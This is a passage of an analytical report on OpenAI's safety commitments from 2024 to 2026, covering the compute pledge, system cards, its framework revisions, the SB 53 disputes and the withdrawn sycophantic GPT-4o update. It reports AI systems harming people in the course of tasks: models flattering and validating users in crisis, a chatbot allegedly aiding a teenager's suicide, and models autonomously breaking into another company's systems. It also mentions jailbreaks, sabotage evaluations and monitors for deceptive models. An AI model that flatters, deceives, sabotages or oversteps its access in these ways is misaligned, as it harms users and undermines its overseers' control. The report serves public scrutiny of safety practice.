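Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, replied nine days later that OpenAI was upholding the commitment, as NDTV (2024) reported. He described it as a commitment to devote at least 20 percent of the compute the company had secured to AI safety over a multi-year period, and maintained that OpenAI had always meant it for work across the company, not for one team. Altman repeated the point online the next day, writing of "safety efforts across the entire company". Kwon's answer on compute contained no steps or figures. The senators had made it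 easier to leave these out by asking for a percentage only if OpenAI was *not* keeping its promise. They had also described the pledge as covering AI safety research in general, which was looser than the original.

Kwon was right that OpenAI had not reserved the compute for one team, and critics who accuse OpenAI of inventing this claim in 2024 are mistaken. The 2023 announcement said that many teams would contribute, and Leike told Wiblin at the time that the compute was for solving the problem, "not necessarily for this particular team". Leike had also corrected himself in the interview with Filan, saying first that the compute was for the team's effort, then that it was for "the effort of aligning superintelligence".

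OpenAI did change the kind of work that counted. The original pledge was for superintelligence alignment, and in the same announcement OpenAI described safety work on current models such as ChatGPT as separate work that would continue. Under Kwon's description, compute for filtering abusive requests or testing the next chatbot could count towards the 20 percent. OpenAI needs to do much of that work to sell its products, so it could meet the new version of the pledge without spending anything more on superintelligence alignment. "Four years" had also become "multi-year", which removed the deadline.

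None of these replies addressed the criticism about compute. Leike had complained that safety was losing to products and that his researchers could not get processors. OpenAI partly addressed the complaint about products by creating the committee only eleven days after he resigned. The company had heard the complaint about processors internally for months before he left, but it never announced an allocation. Governance reform also required much less of the company than providing the processors. A committee uses no chips and delays a product only if it decides to, whereas 20 units a year would have taken a fifth of the assumed 2023 capacity away from other uses from the first day.

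### What became of the work

OpenAI folded the Superalignment team's research into its wider research organization. John Schulman, a cofounder and then head of alignment science, left for Anthropic in August 2024. That month, Goldman (2024) reported in *Exodus at OpenAI* that nearly half of the company's staff working on AGI safety had left, according to a former researcher's estimate. Several of the departures were public, but the overall figure comes from that one former employee.

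In September 2024 Altman announced a "mission alignment" team under Joshua Achiam. Its job was to promote OpenAI's stated mission, so it did not replace the Superalignment team despite its name. It had seven employees when OpenAI disbanded it in early 2026 and gave Achiam the title of chief futurist, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Achiam had left by August. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, also left that summer, after OpenAI merged its safety and research teams under one vice president, Mia Glaese. TNW counted the merger as the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organization under a research leader. Wired reported that the teams aligning OpenAI's most powerful models were in a messy reorganization, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026).

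The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had broken up its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks such as help with biological weapons. A spokesperson quoted in TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) denied this and said that specialists in each risk now reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The newspaper and the spokesperson may be describing the same arrangement in different words.

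Reorganizing safety work doesn't necessarily reduce it. Researchers who work alongside the people training the models may hear of problems sooner and get processors more easily. But a merged department has no senior leader whose only job is to argue for safety research's share of compute, and Kahn's sources blamed the Superalignment team's troubles on the loss of such a leader.

Compute figures could settle whether the work grew or shrank, but OpenAI does not appear to have published any that bear on the pledge. The closest figure is in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which OpenAI released in August 2026 after its models broke into another company's systems. It estimated that automated monitoring of OpenAI's models used about 20 percent as much compute as the activity being monitored. The match with the pledge is a coincidence, since the estimate is relative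 to the monitored activity and not to all of OpenAI's compute. If that activity made up a tenth of the total, for example, monitoring it would take another 2 percent. The monitoring also checks current models for dangerous behavior, while the pledge was for research into controlling much more capable ones.

OpenAI had paused many research workloads while it rebuilt its security, and it wrote in the same document that safety and alignment work would be the first to move to the new systems. This was a better sign for alignment researchers, since the Superalignment team had been unable to get that kind of priority in 2024. OpenAI did not say how much compute the work would receive after the move.

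Commercial secrecy is a weak reason for withholding the number. OpenAI has published its total computing capacity for 2023 to 2025, and it could report progress on the pledge as a percentage of the July 2023 base without revealing anything about its current projects. If compute did triple each year, 1 percent of the total in the fourth year would be 27 units, more than the whole pledge if it meant 5 units a year. By late 2026 OpenAI could probably have kept, and shown that it had kept, at least the smallest version of its promise with a small share of its compute.

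## Missing system cards and the Safety Evaluations Hub, 2025 to 2026

OpenAI had already fallen behind on giving researchers a fifth of its processors. In early 2025 it also fell behind on publishing safety reports, which takes far fewer resources. It launched one product weeks before publishing the system card and another without a card, and it reportedly gave testers much less time than before.

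OpenAI had promised more in July 2023, when it and six other companies volunteered at the White House to publish a report on every significant new model. Each report was to cover the company's safety tests, the model's limits and the results of deliberate attempts to make it misbehave. The commitment applied only to models more powerful overall than the industry frontier at the time, which included GPT-4. The companies left it unclear whether this threshold would rise as better models appeared.

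At the Seoul summit in May 2024, OpenAI and other developers pledged to publish safety frameworks like OpenAI's existing Preparedness Framework. OpenAI also promised more time for testing and said it would not release a model rated above "Medium" risk until safeguards had brought the rating back down. Nobody could enforce these promises, so their value depended on how OpenAI interpreted them.

### Late and missing reports

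Deep Research is a tool in ChatGPT that searches the web for several minutes and writes a report on what it finds. OpenAI launched it on 2 February 2025 for subscribers paying $200 a month, but published the system card only on 25 February, as it extended the tool to cheaper plans. The company wrote in the card that it had tested the model before the first launch. If so, it withheld the results for 23 days while customers used the product. They showed that this was the first OpenAI model to reach "Medium" risk for cybersecurity.

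On 11 April the Financial Times, citing eight people familiar with the process, reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups days for safety tests that had once taken months. Testers of GPT-4 had six months, while some testers of o3, a model due later in April, had less than a week. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. Automation shortens the work of putting thousands of fixed questions to a model, but it helps much less when an outside expert is looking for a failure nobody has thought of yet. Less than a year earlier, OpenAI had said that such work needed more time. The six months for GPT-4 began before ChatGPT existed, when a delay put few sales at risk. GPT-4 is therefore an unusually generous standard for comparison, but the timing also supports the critics' view that commercial pressure shortened the tests.

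Three days later OpenAI released GPT-4.1, a family of models for software developers, without a system card. OpenAI said GPT-4.1 would not get one because it was "not a frontier model." Whether the White House commitment covered GPT-4.1 depends on whether the companies meant a fixed standard or one that rose with the industry. If the standard was fixed at GPT-4's level, GPT-4.1 was well above it, since it beat even the newer GPT-4o by 21.4 points on a software engineering test, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-4.1 in ChatGPT, Responding to Strong User Demand*. If the standard rose with the industry, OpenAI could argue that its own reasoning models had already overtaken GPT-4.1. OpenAI's explanation works only on the second reading, which would also let a developer sell a long series of models just behind the best without reporting on any of them.

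OpenAI had not applied the label consistently either. Seven weeks earlier, it had published a full *GPT-4.5 System Card*, and the first version said that GPT-4.5 was not a frontier model. OpenAI soon deleted that line, but it later gave the same reason for not publishing a system card for GPT-4.1.

Without a system card for GPT-4.1, customers had to rely on outsiders for safety testing. CyberScoop's *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing* describes how SplxAI, a company that tests AI products for weaknesses, built a financial-advice chatbot with 11 explicit security rules. In more than 1,000 simulated conversations, it found GPT-4.1 three times as likely as GPT-4o to go off topic and allow deliberate misuse. SplxAI sells this kind of testing. It had also written its rules for the older model, so part of the gap may reflect a poor fit between the rules and GPT-4.1. Its staff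 got better results after rewriting the instructions from scratch, which took four or five hours. But OpenAI marketed GPT-4.1 as an improvement on GPT-4o, so many businesses would have reused their old instructions, and a system card could have warned them.

When CyberScoop asked about its policy, OpenAI cited the limit in its 2023 commitments and several passages of a new Preparedness Framework. It had published the new framework on 15 April, the day after GPT-4.1 came out. OpenAI described o3 and o4-mini, released on 16 April, as its first launch under the new version. The company was thus defending the GPT-4.1 launch partly with rules it had not yet published when the model came out. It may not have needed those rules, because the older version also concentrated on frontier models.

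### The revision of the Preparedness Framework

The new framework changed what OpenAI tested for as well as when. Until April 2025, the company rated each major model on its ability to persuade people, alongside its skills in areas such as biology and hacking. The new framework dropped persuasion and kept three categories: biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports that OpenAI would instead restrict political campaigning and lobbying in its terms of service and watch for violations after release.

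OpenAI reserved the framework for dangers that were severe, measurable and hard to undo, and persuasion fits that description poorly. A safety researcher outside the company told Goldman and Kahn that persuasion is hard to evaluate before release and more ambiguous than help with a biological weapon, because it can also do good. Researchers at Cornell and MIT, for example, had found that chatbots could lead people to question conspiracy theories. Courtney Radsch, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, said persuasion could still be extremely dangerous for children, people who know little about AI and people in authoritarian states.

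The timing strengthens the critics' case. Several earlier models had scored "Medium" on persuasion, one step below the rating that would have blocked a launch until OpenAI found safeguards that worked. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology said it would be troubling if companies gave a risk less priority just as their systems were approaching it. No model OpenAI had announced had reached the rating that would block a launch, so the record doesn't show that the company changed the rule to get a product released.

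Oren Etzioni's criticism is useful evidence because it changed direction. He had thought the fanfare over GPT-2 excessive, but in 2025 he said OpenAI was making a mistake by treating deception as a lower-priority risk, given how persuasive language models had become. He also wondered whether the company was simply chasing revenue.

OpenAI also wrote that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. This is partly reasonable, because withholding a capability protects few people if anyone can already get it elsewhere. But the clause lets the least careful developer determine OpenAI's minimum safeguards, since OpenAI promises only to exceed that developer's by some unspecified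 amount. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute saw the clause as part of a race to the bottom.

OpenAI also changed how it rates models. It used to rate a model after adding safeguards, but under the new policy it rates the model's raw capability and then asks whether the safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI could release a dangerous but well-protected model under either policy. The change was therefore smaller than it sounded in Goldman and Kahn's report, which said that OpenAI would now consider releasing "high risk" models with suitable protections, having previously ruled out anything above medium.

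Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, noticed that the new framework no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, a change that attracted less attention. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a narrow set of examples, and testers use it to discover how dangerous a determined user could make a model. A model that gives vague answers about viruses might give expert ones after extra training in virology. OpenAI told the Financial Times that there was no agreed recipe for such tests. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes running them later that year for gpt-oss, a model whose files anyone could download and retrain, and calls the work resource-intensive.

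Adler did not object to the revision as a whole, and was glad that OpenAI had updated a document it was not strictly required to have. He also thought removing a commitment was better than keeping it and ignoring it. But he wanted OpenAI to state openly that it had backed off, which would have taken one sentence.

### What the Safety Evaluations Hub measured

On 14 May 2025, a month after the GPT-4.1 launch, OpenAI opened the Safety Evaluations Hub, a web page of test scores. System cards record how a model performs at release. OpenAI intended the Hub to keep publishing scores after release and to let readers compare models. Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content* lists GPT-4.1 among the models covered, so critics who objected to its lack of a system card did get some of the missing scores.

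OpenAI's *Safety evaluations hub* (2025) sets out four kinds of test, all on text.

- **Disallowed content.** OpenAI measured how often a model avoided producing material that broke the company's rules, and how often it complied with harmless requests. The second score stops a model from looking safe by refusing everything.
- **Jailbreaks**, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. For one set of these, OpenAI scored the model only against the most effective tenth of the attacks on each prompt.
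- **Hallucinations**, or factual errors. The model answered about 4,000 short factual questions, plus a set about people, without access to the web.
- **Instruction hierarchy.** These tests checked whether a model obeyed OpenAI's instructions over those of the business using it, and the business's over the user's.

The jailbreak score was a good choice because it measures resistance to only the most effective tenth of attacks. If one of ten attacks always works on a certain prompt and the other nine never do, the model resists 90 percent of the attacks on average, but it scores zero because an attacker who knows the right one will succeed every time.

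The Hub left out tests of biological and chemical knowledge, hacking and AI self-improvement, which matter most for catastrophic harm. It also had nothing on images, sound or flattery, although OpenAI had withdrawn a ChatGPT update about two weeks earlier because it flattered users. OpenAI called the results a subset and a "snapshot" and advised people to read them together with its system cards, but GPT-4.1 had no system card. Engadget pointed to a more basic limit, that OpenAI ran the tests itself and decided which results to show.

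On the day the Hub opened, CNBC published a report in which experts accused Silicon Valley's AI companies of putting products ahead of research and safety, and OpenAI brought GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT, where many more people could use it. OpenAI could not have built the Hub in response to an article that appeared the same morning, although reporters usually ask for comment some days ahead. The GPT-4.1 launch more likely explains the date, because it was bound to revive questions about the missing report. Johannes Heidecke, then head of safety systems, addressed those questions that day. He argued that the model added no new ways of interacting with ChatGPT and was not more intelligent than o3, which had a card. This is a reasonable argument about catastrophic risk, but it doesn't cover the ordinary failures that SplxAI had found, because a weaker model can still be easier to misuse.

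OpenAI promised to update the Hub "periodically" but gave no schedule. One surviving copy lists the launch date as its last update, but somebody may have saved it that day, so it is little evidence of how often OpenAI updated the page. By February 2026 OpenAI was using a harder set of tests for disallowed content because its models had come close to full marks on the old one. This was good practice, but it made the Hub less useful for its main purpose of letting readers follow scores over time. OpenAI now collects its system cards on a separate site called Deployment Safety, which has largely replaced the Hub and contains far more detail. OpenAI appears never to have published a full card for GPT-4.1.

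### Later cards and California's law

GPT-4.1 turned out to be an exception. The table shows how OpenAI documented its main releases before and after it.

| Release | Launch | Safety documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Research | February 2025 | Card 23 days later |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | Card at launch |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | No card; some scores on the Hub a month later |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | Card at launch |
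| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Card at launch, with smaller versions in an appendix |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | Addendum to the GPT-5 card |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | Card at launch |
| GPT-5.6 | July 2026 | Card, without the risk tiers OpenAI had announced in May |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Card, without the risk tiers |

The change is clearest in the smaller models. In April 2025, OpenAI had published nothing on GPT-4.1-nano, the smallest model in the GPT-4.1 family. The *GPT-5 system card* names a direct successor to it and includes test results for the smaller models in an appendix. The *GPT-5.1 system card addendum* covers the kind of modest upgrade that had gone without a report that spring, and adds tests for signs of psychosis, mania and unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT.

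The later cards also contain results that OpenAI had little commercial reason to advertise. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), which covers a model for writing software, reports that hired testers found six prompts that consistently got past one of its main safeguards, a system that blocks dangerous cybersecurity requests. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, took about ten hours to develop its own. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, scored the model 0.88 out of 1 on its ability to sabotage AI research when told to, up from 0.75 for GPT-5.2. However, Mowshowitz notes in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding* that Anthropic released a new model on the same day with a 212-page card, while OpenAI provided much less text and fewer test results.

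OpenAI requires outside testers to get its written approval before they publish their work, according to contract extracts it released in November 2025. The company said that it checks for confidential information and factual accuracy, and that it never ties payment to the results. It had approved reports by several groups, including Apollo. The contracts still let OpenAI block criticism based on privileged access, and outsiders cannot see whether it has ever done so.

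Disclosure became compulsory in January 2026, when California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect. The act requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and release a report with each new frontier model. It also forbids misleading statements about compliance. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that lawmakers have increasingly built companies' own frameworks into legal reporting requirements. Companies can still choose weak rules, but breaking them now violates state law.

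Under SB 53, OpenAI also no longer decides which models count as "frontier models." The act defines them as models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. OpenAI has not published how many operations it used to train GPT-4.1, so it is unclear whether the law would have required a report on it.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first test of the new law came within weeks, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026. It was the first model OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity. Under the Preparedness Framework, that rating called for several protections, including safeguards against misalignment when OpenAI's own staff use the model on a large scale. These safeguards are meant to catch a model that deceives its developers, sabotages their research or hides what it can do.

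The Midas Project, one of the two groups behind the OpenAI Files, alleged that OpenAI had launched the model without those safeguards. Doing so would have violated OpenAI's own framework and therefore SB 53. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). It said the safeguards were necessary only when high cyber skill occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated this autonomy.

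OpenAI had anticipated the objection in the system card, writing that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was ambiguous and could suggest that the safeguards applied regardless of autonomy. It promised to clarify its intended meaning in a later version. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the relevant documents and found no ambiguity. Gallagher reports in the Midas Project article *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that Adler and Mowshowitz reached the same conclusion.

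The case depends on OpenAI's interpretation of the rule, because the company conceded most of the other points. It had been monitoring its staff's use of such models for five months, but the system reviewed activity only after it happened. OpenAI wrote that this would not be adequate for the formal safeguards report the framework requires, so if the rule applied, the company had not met it.

The evidence on autonomy was also limited. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust test for it and relied on substitutes. The same card said the model's success in simulated break-ins suggested improved "long-horizon autonomy". Testers from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model was still making progress on difficult tasks after tens of hours. But it solved none of the challenges in an outside test of planning and carrying out attacks in several stages. The model was clearly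 becoming more autonomous, but OpenAI had not yet set a threshold for autonomy, so nobody had shown that the model had crossed one.

OpenAI could not rule out that the model had High cyber skills, so it treated the model as High. But when it could not properly measure the model's autonomy, it assumed that the model fell short of High. OpenAI had already prepared the protections that a High cyber rating triggered, but it admitted that it lacked the ones that a High autonomy rating would have triggered. Building them first would have delayed a product that OpenAI hoped would help it retake the lead in AI coding, and Anthropic released its own new model that same week.

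Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, pointed out that SB 53 lets a company adopt a plan of its choice and change it as needed, provided it doesn't violate the plan or lie about it. OpenAI could therefore have rewritten the sentence before the launch. That would have removed the legal question, but it would have exposed OpenAI to the complaint that it was loosening a rule to ship a product.

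The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. In July, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, after working on their own for days. *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already crossed its own red lines* (Nolan, 2026) reports Johnston's argument that OpenAI could no longer claim that its models lacked autonomy. The break-in shows how quickly a safeguard that OpenAI had judged unnecessary became relevant. It does not prove that OpenAI was wrong about GPT-5.3-Codex in February, because it involved different and more capable models. By August, OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

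### Criticism or legal duty

In May 2026, thirteen months after critics objected to the removal of persuasion from its risk categories, OpenAI restored it as "harmful manipulation" in a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which also lists loss of control. OpenAI said the document explained how its practices fit California's law and the European Union's code of practice for AI developers. The critics may have influenced the officials who wrote those rules, but OpenAI restored the category only once it had a legal reason to, not when the critics asked for it.

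OpenAI has been slow to apply even that document, in which it undertook to place each new model in one of three risk tiers for each category. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports a second complaint by the Midas Project, which says that the cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra contain no tiers. OpenAI again said that it was confident in its compliance and that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. It had used that framework to rate Astra's cyber skills "Critical", the highest level, and announced the rating in *Path to Astra* before the model's release. This was a significant and unflattering disclosure. But the framework has no rating for loss of control, the danger that the summer's incidents had made most pressing, so OpenAI's answer does not address the central part of the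 complaint.

No public ruling has settled either allegation. California subpoenaed OpenAI in September over the Hugging Face incident and was also monitoring the industry's compliance with state law, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The state sued in November. The department's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of failing to follow its own internal policies, but the opening page cites unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53.

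Fear of SB 53's fines cannot explain much of OpenAI's behavior. The maximum is $1 million per violation, about ten minutes of revenue at OpenAI's late-2026 rate. A lawsuit or a public finding that it had misled people would hurt more, especially before a stock-market listing. OpenAI also urged California in August to extend SB 53, which it had once opposed, to models still in training (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Because the proposal would also bind its rivals, it would put OpenAI at less of a disadvantage than a promise it made alone. The proposal covered only models that could get past another organization's security and expose its confidential information. It would not have resolved the Midas Project's complaints, which were about whether OpenAI follows the rules it has already written.

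The best evidence that OpenAI listened comes from 2025, before the California law applied. In April, critics faulted OpenAI for releasing GPT-4.1 without a safety report. OpenAI published some of the model's scores in May, and by November it was documenting even a minor upgrade. Legal pressure was growing by then, since the EU's obligations for general-purpose models began in August and California's governor signed SB 53 in September. But OpenAI had published full system cards for GPT-4.5 and o3 before either date, so it did not need a law to resume the practice. It made this concession fairly quickly and kept to it, but the change required little of the company. OpenAI announced no comparable change in response to the more demanding requests critics made that spring, for longer testing and for routine tests of fine-tuned models.

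## The withdrawn ChatGPT update of April 2025 and later harm to users

Eleven days after launching GPT-4.1 without a system card, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model at the time. The update made the model so sycophantic that OpenAI withdrew the update within days. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of truth or their interests. OpenAI reversed itself faster than in any of the earlier cases and published an unusually frank account of its mistake. Within four months, however, users had demanded GPT-4o back after OpenAI removed it, and a family was suing the company over their son's death.

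### From release to review in nine days

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished on Friday. People soon posted examples of absurd praise. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (Willison, 2025) cites one in which ChatGPT called a plan to sell "shit on a stick" genius. Other examples were alarming. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), one user told ChatGPT that they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, and it replied that it was proud of them.

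By Sunday OpenAI's staff could see that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday 28 April they began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, late on Tuesday (VentureBeat, 2025). The company wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, but it gave few details. Willison called the post "relatively thin", and a user on OpenAI's forum complained in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)* that the explanation avoided the main concern.

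On 2 May OpenAI released a much longer review. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, was delighted with it and compared it to the reports engineers write after a service fails. The review came only three days after the first post, so OpenAI's staff had probably started it before they read the complaints about that post. Still, it gave critics the detail they had asked for, including facts that made the company look careless.

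### How thumbs-up data weakened the check on flattery

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains the fault by describing how the company trains its updates. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers to a prompt, and developers score those answers with reward signals. Each signal measures one quality, such as accuracy, safety or how much users like the answer. Training then makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answers that scored well. The signals have different weights, so adding a new one can change the model's behavior even if nobody alters the others.

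The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down is often useful because it usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

In an example with invented numbers, a candid answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on the thumbs signal, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. The model learns to prefer whichever answer has the higher weighted total.

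| Weight of main signal | Weight of thumbs signal | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| 70% | 30% | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| 60% | 40% | 0.64 | 0.66 |

If two changes each move ten points of weight away from the main signal, together they put the flattering answer ahead, though either one alone leaves the candid answer ahead. This matches OpenAI's report that each change had looked beneficial when its staff tested it individually. The update also included fresher data and better use of ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations. OpenAI found that memory made the flattery worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so generally.

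### Why the launch went ahead

OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared sets of questions before release, generally looked good. But none of the evaluations it used to approve launches measured sycophancy, even though flattery was against the Model Spec, its published rules for model behavior. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users, so a model could pass them even if its sycophancy endangered users who meant no harm.

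OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the update to a small group of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. These users seemed to like it. The measures included thumbs-up ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use. Because the test relied on the same kind of approval that had skewed the training, it was unlikely to reveal that people were approving of the wrong things.

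Some of OpenAI's expert testers reported that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, though some were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between their impressions and the favorable numbers. It launched the update because trial users liked it, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

OpenAI began the rollback three days after completing the release, but it had overruled its own testers before the release, so how quickly it responded depends on whose objections are counted. The testers' warning was vague, and OpenAI does not say that anyone asked for a delay. This is therefore a milder case than that of the Superalignment team, whose repeated requests for compute were refused by managers. Still, OpenAI gave trial users' approval more weight than its testers' unease when the two conflicted.

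The Georgetown brief, written by former senior technologists at US government agencies, links the update to earlier departures of safety researchers and to shorter testing. The sequence suggests a connection, but OpenAI's account points to a different failure. Staff noticed the problem, and having more of them would have helped only if managers had given their judgment more weight.

OpenAI gave up little by withdrawing the update, since many users were mocking it and the previous version was ready to put back. The changes OpenAI promised afterwards could require much greater sacrifices, because a company that takes its testers' doubts seriously will sometimes have to hold back an update that users like.

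### Which promises outsiders can confirm

In the review of 2 May, OpenAI promised six changes to how it approves updates. The table sets them against the public evidence.

| Promise | Public evidence |
|---|---|
| Treat problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality as reasons to block a launch | Unconfirmed; the public seldom learns of a launch that a company blocks |
| Sometimes let volunteers try a version before release | Unconfirmed |
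| Give hands-on testing more weight in final decisions | Unconfirmed; the decisions are internal |
| Improve offline evaluations and A/B tests | Partly confirmed; the GPT-5 system card of August 2025 includes a sycophancy test |
| Measure better how well models follow the Model Spec | Unconfirmed |
| Announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations | Partly confirmed; OpenAI documented the modest GPT-5.1 upgrade that November |

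In its first post, OpenAI had also promised a choice of default personalities, which it later delivered. At the end of July, Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged for independent verification.

The promise to block launches matters most and is the hardest to check. OpenAI could show that it had kept this promise by describing an update its testers had stopped some months earlier. That would reveal little to competitors.

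### The return and retirement of GPT-4o

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) describes GPT-4o as known for its people-pleasing style, and some users had become attached to it. The restored model was not the version withdrawn in April, but it did worse than GPT-5 on OpenAI's own test of sycophancy.

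OpenAI (2026) later explained that some subscribers had needed more time to move creative work to another model and had preferred GPT-4o's warmth. These are reasonable grounds for a transition period. There is also a safety reason to remove a model gradually, since a sudden removal might distress people who depend on a chatbot emotionally. But OpenAI did not mention sycophancy in its explanation, although three months before the protests it had promised to treat sycophancy as seriously as other safety risks.

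OpenAI announced on 29 January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that newer models offered similar warmth, with styles such as "Friendly" and controls for enthusiasm, and that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure probably understates the model's popularity among people who could select it, because OpenAI had restored it only for subscribers.

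The protests resumed, and #keep4o organizers accused OpenAI of breaking promises about the model's future and giving too little notice (*#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE*, 2026). The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Retires GPT-4o Model* (2026) relays a report that some users threatened to cancel their subscriptions and wrote to investors, including Microsoft and SoftBank. Others tried to build their own versions of GPT-4o, according to *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). OpenAI went ahead with the retirement but kept the model available to outside developers.

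Safety critics disliked GPT-4o, but OpenAI justified retiring it by citing low usage and better replacements. Few people still used the model by February, so OpenAI had much less to lose by retiring it than it had in August. The decision is weak evidence of whether OpenAI would retire a popular model because it was risky.

### The Raine lawsuit and protections for teenagers

On 26 August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Sam Altman over the death of their son Adam, who died by suicide that April at 16. Adam had started using ChatGPT for homework in September 2024 and later confided in it about his mental health. His parents allege that it gave him information about suicide methods, helped him write a note and discouraged him from talking to them. They blame GPT-4o's humanlike manner and sycophancy, which they call the result of "deliberate design choices" (quoted in Fortune, 2025).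 They also allege that Altman brought forward GPT-4o's 2024 launch to compete with Google, leaving too little time for safety testing.

Adam died on 11 April, two weeks before OpenAI finished rolling out the sycophantic update, so that update cannot have contributed to his death. This timing makes the suit more damaging to OpenAI's account of the episode, because the company had presented the update as a departure from a more balanced model and responded by restoring the previous version. Adam had used an earlier version of GPT-4o, quite possibly the one OpenAI restored. If the Raines are right, the rollback removed the obvious sycophancy but left a less conspicuous form of the same danger in place.

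OpenAI denied responsibility in November. It argued that Adam had experienced suicidal thoughts for years before using ChatGPT, that he had evaded its safeguards and broken its terms of use, and that the chatbot had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. Those referrals support OpenAI's claim that ChatGPT offered help, but they also suggest that the system repeatedly detected the danger while the conversations continued.

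The Los Angeles Times (2025) reported that the family wanted OpenAI to verify users' ages, require parental consent and controls for minors, and automatically end conversations that turned to methods of suicide or self-harm.

| Preceding event | OpenAI's measure | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raine lawsuit, 26 August 2025 | Published a list of planned safeguards | Same day |
| Raine lawsuit | Announced parental controls, 2 September | 7 days |
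| The Raines' testimony to a Senate committee, mid-September | Launched parental controls, end of September | About two weeks |
| Further families' lawsuits, early November | Published the mental-health tests for GPT-5.1, November | Days |
| Lawsuit over a killing allegedly linked to ChatGPT, December | Had age prediction running in most markets by 29 January 2026 | Less than two months |

The shortest intervals are poor evidence that one event caused the next. OpenAI could not have designed its GPT-5.1 tests in the few days after the November suits, and it must have started work on age prediction well before December. The parental controls have the clearest connection to the Raines, because the family had asked for them and OpenAI announced them a week later. They were working about five weeks after the suit.

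OpenAI introduced parental controls only after a family sued, though it had earlier reasons to act. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) notes that another chatbot company, Character.AI, had faced a similar lawsuit the previous fall. OpenAI wrote in its May review that people increasingly used ChatGPT for deeply personal advice and that it needed to treat such use with great care. In June, a New York Times investigation described users whose delusions ChatGPT had encouraged, and a spokeswoman responded that OpenAI was working to understand and reduce the problem.

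The Raines wanted age verification, and age prediction was a weaker form of it because it only estimates whether a user is under 18. It also served a commercial purpose, since by separating teenagers from adults, OpenAI could protect teenagers more strictly while loosening the rules for adults. OpenAI presented age prediction as support for a version of ChatGPT that gives adults more freedom, in the same post where it promised fewer unnecessary refusals and less "preachy" answers.

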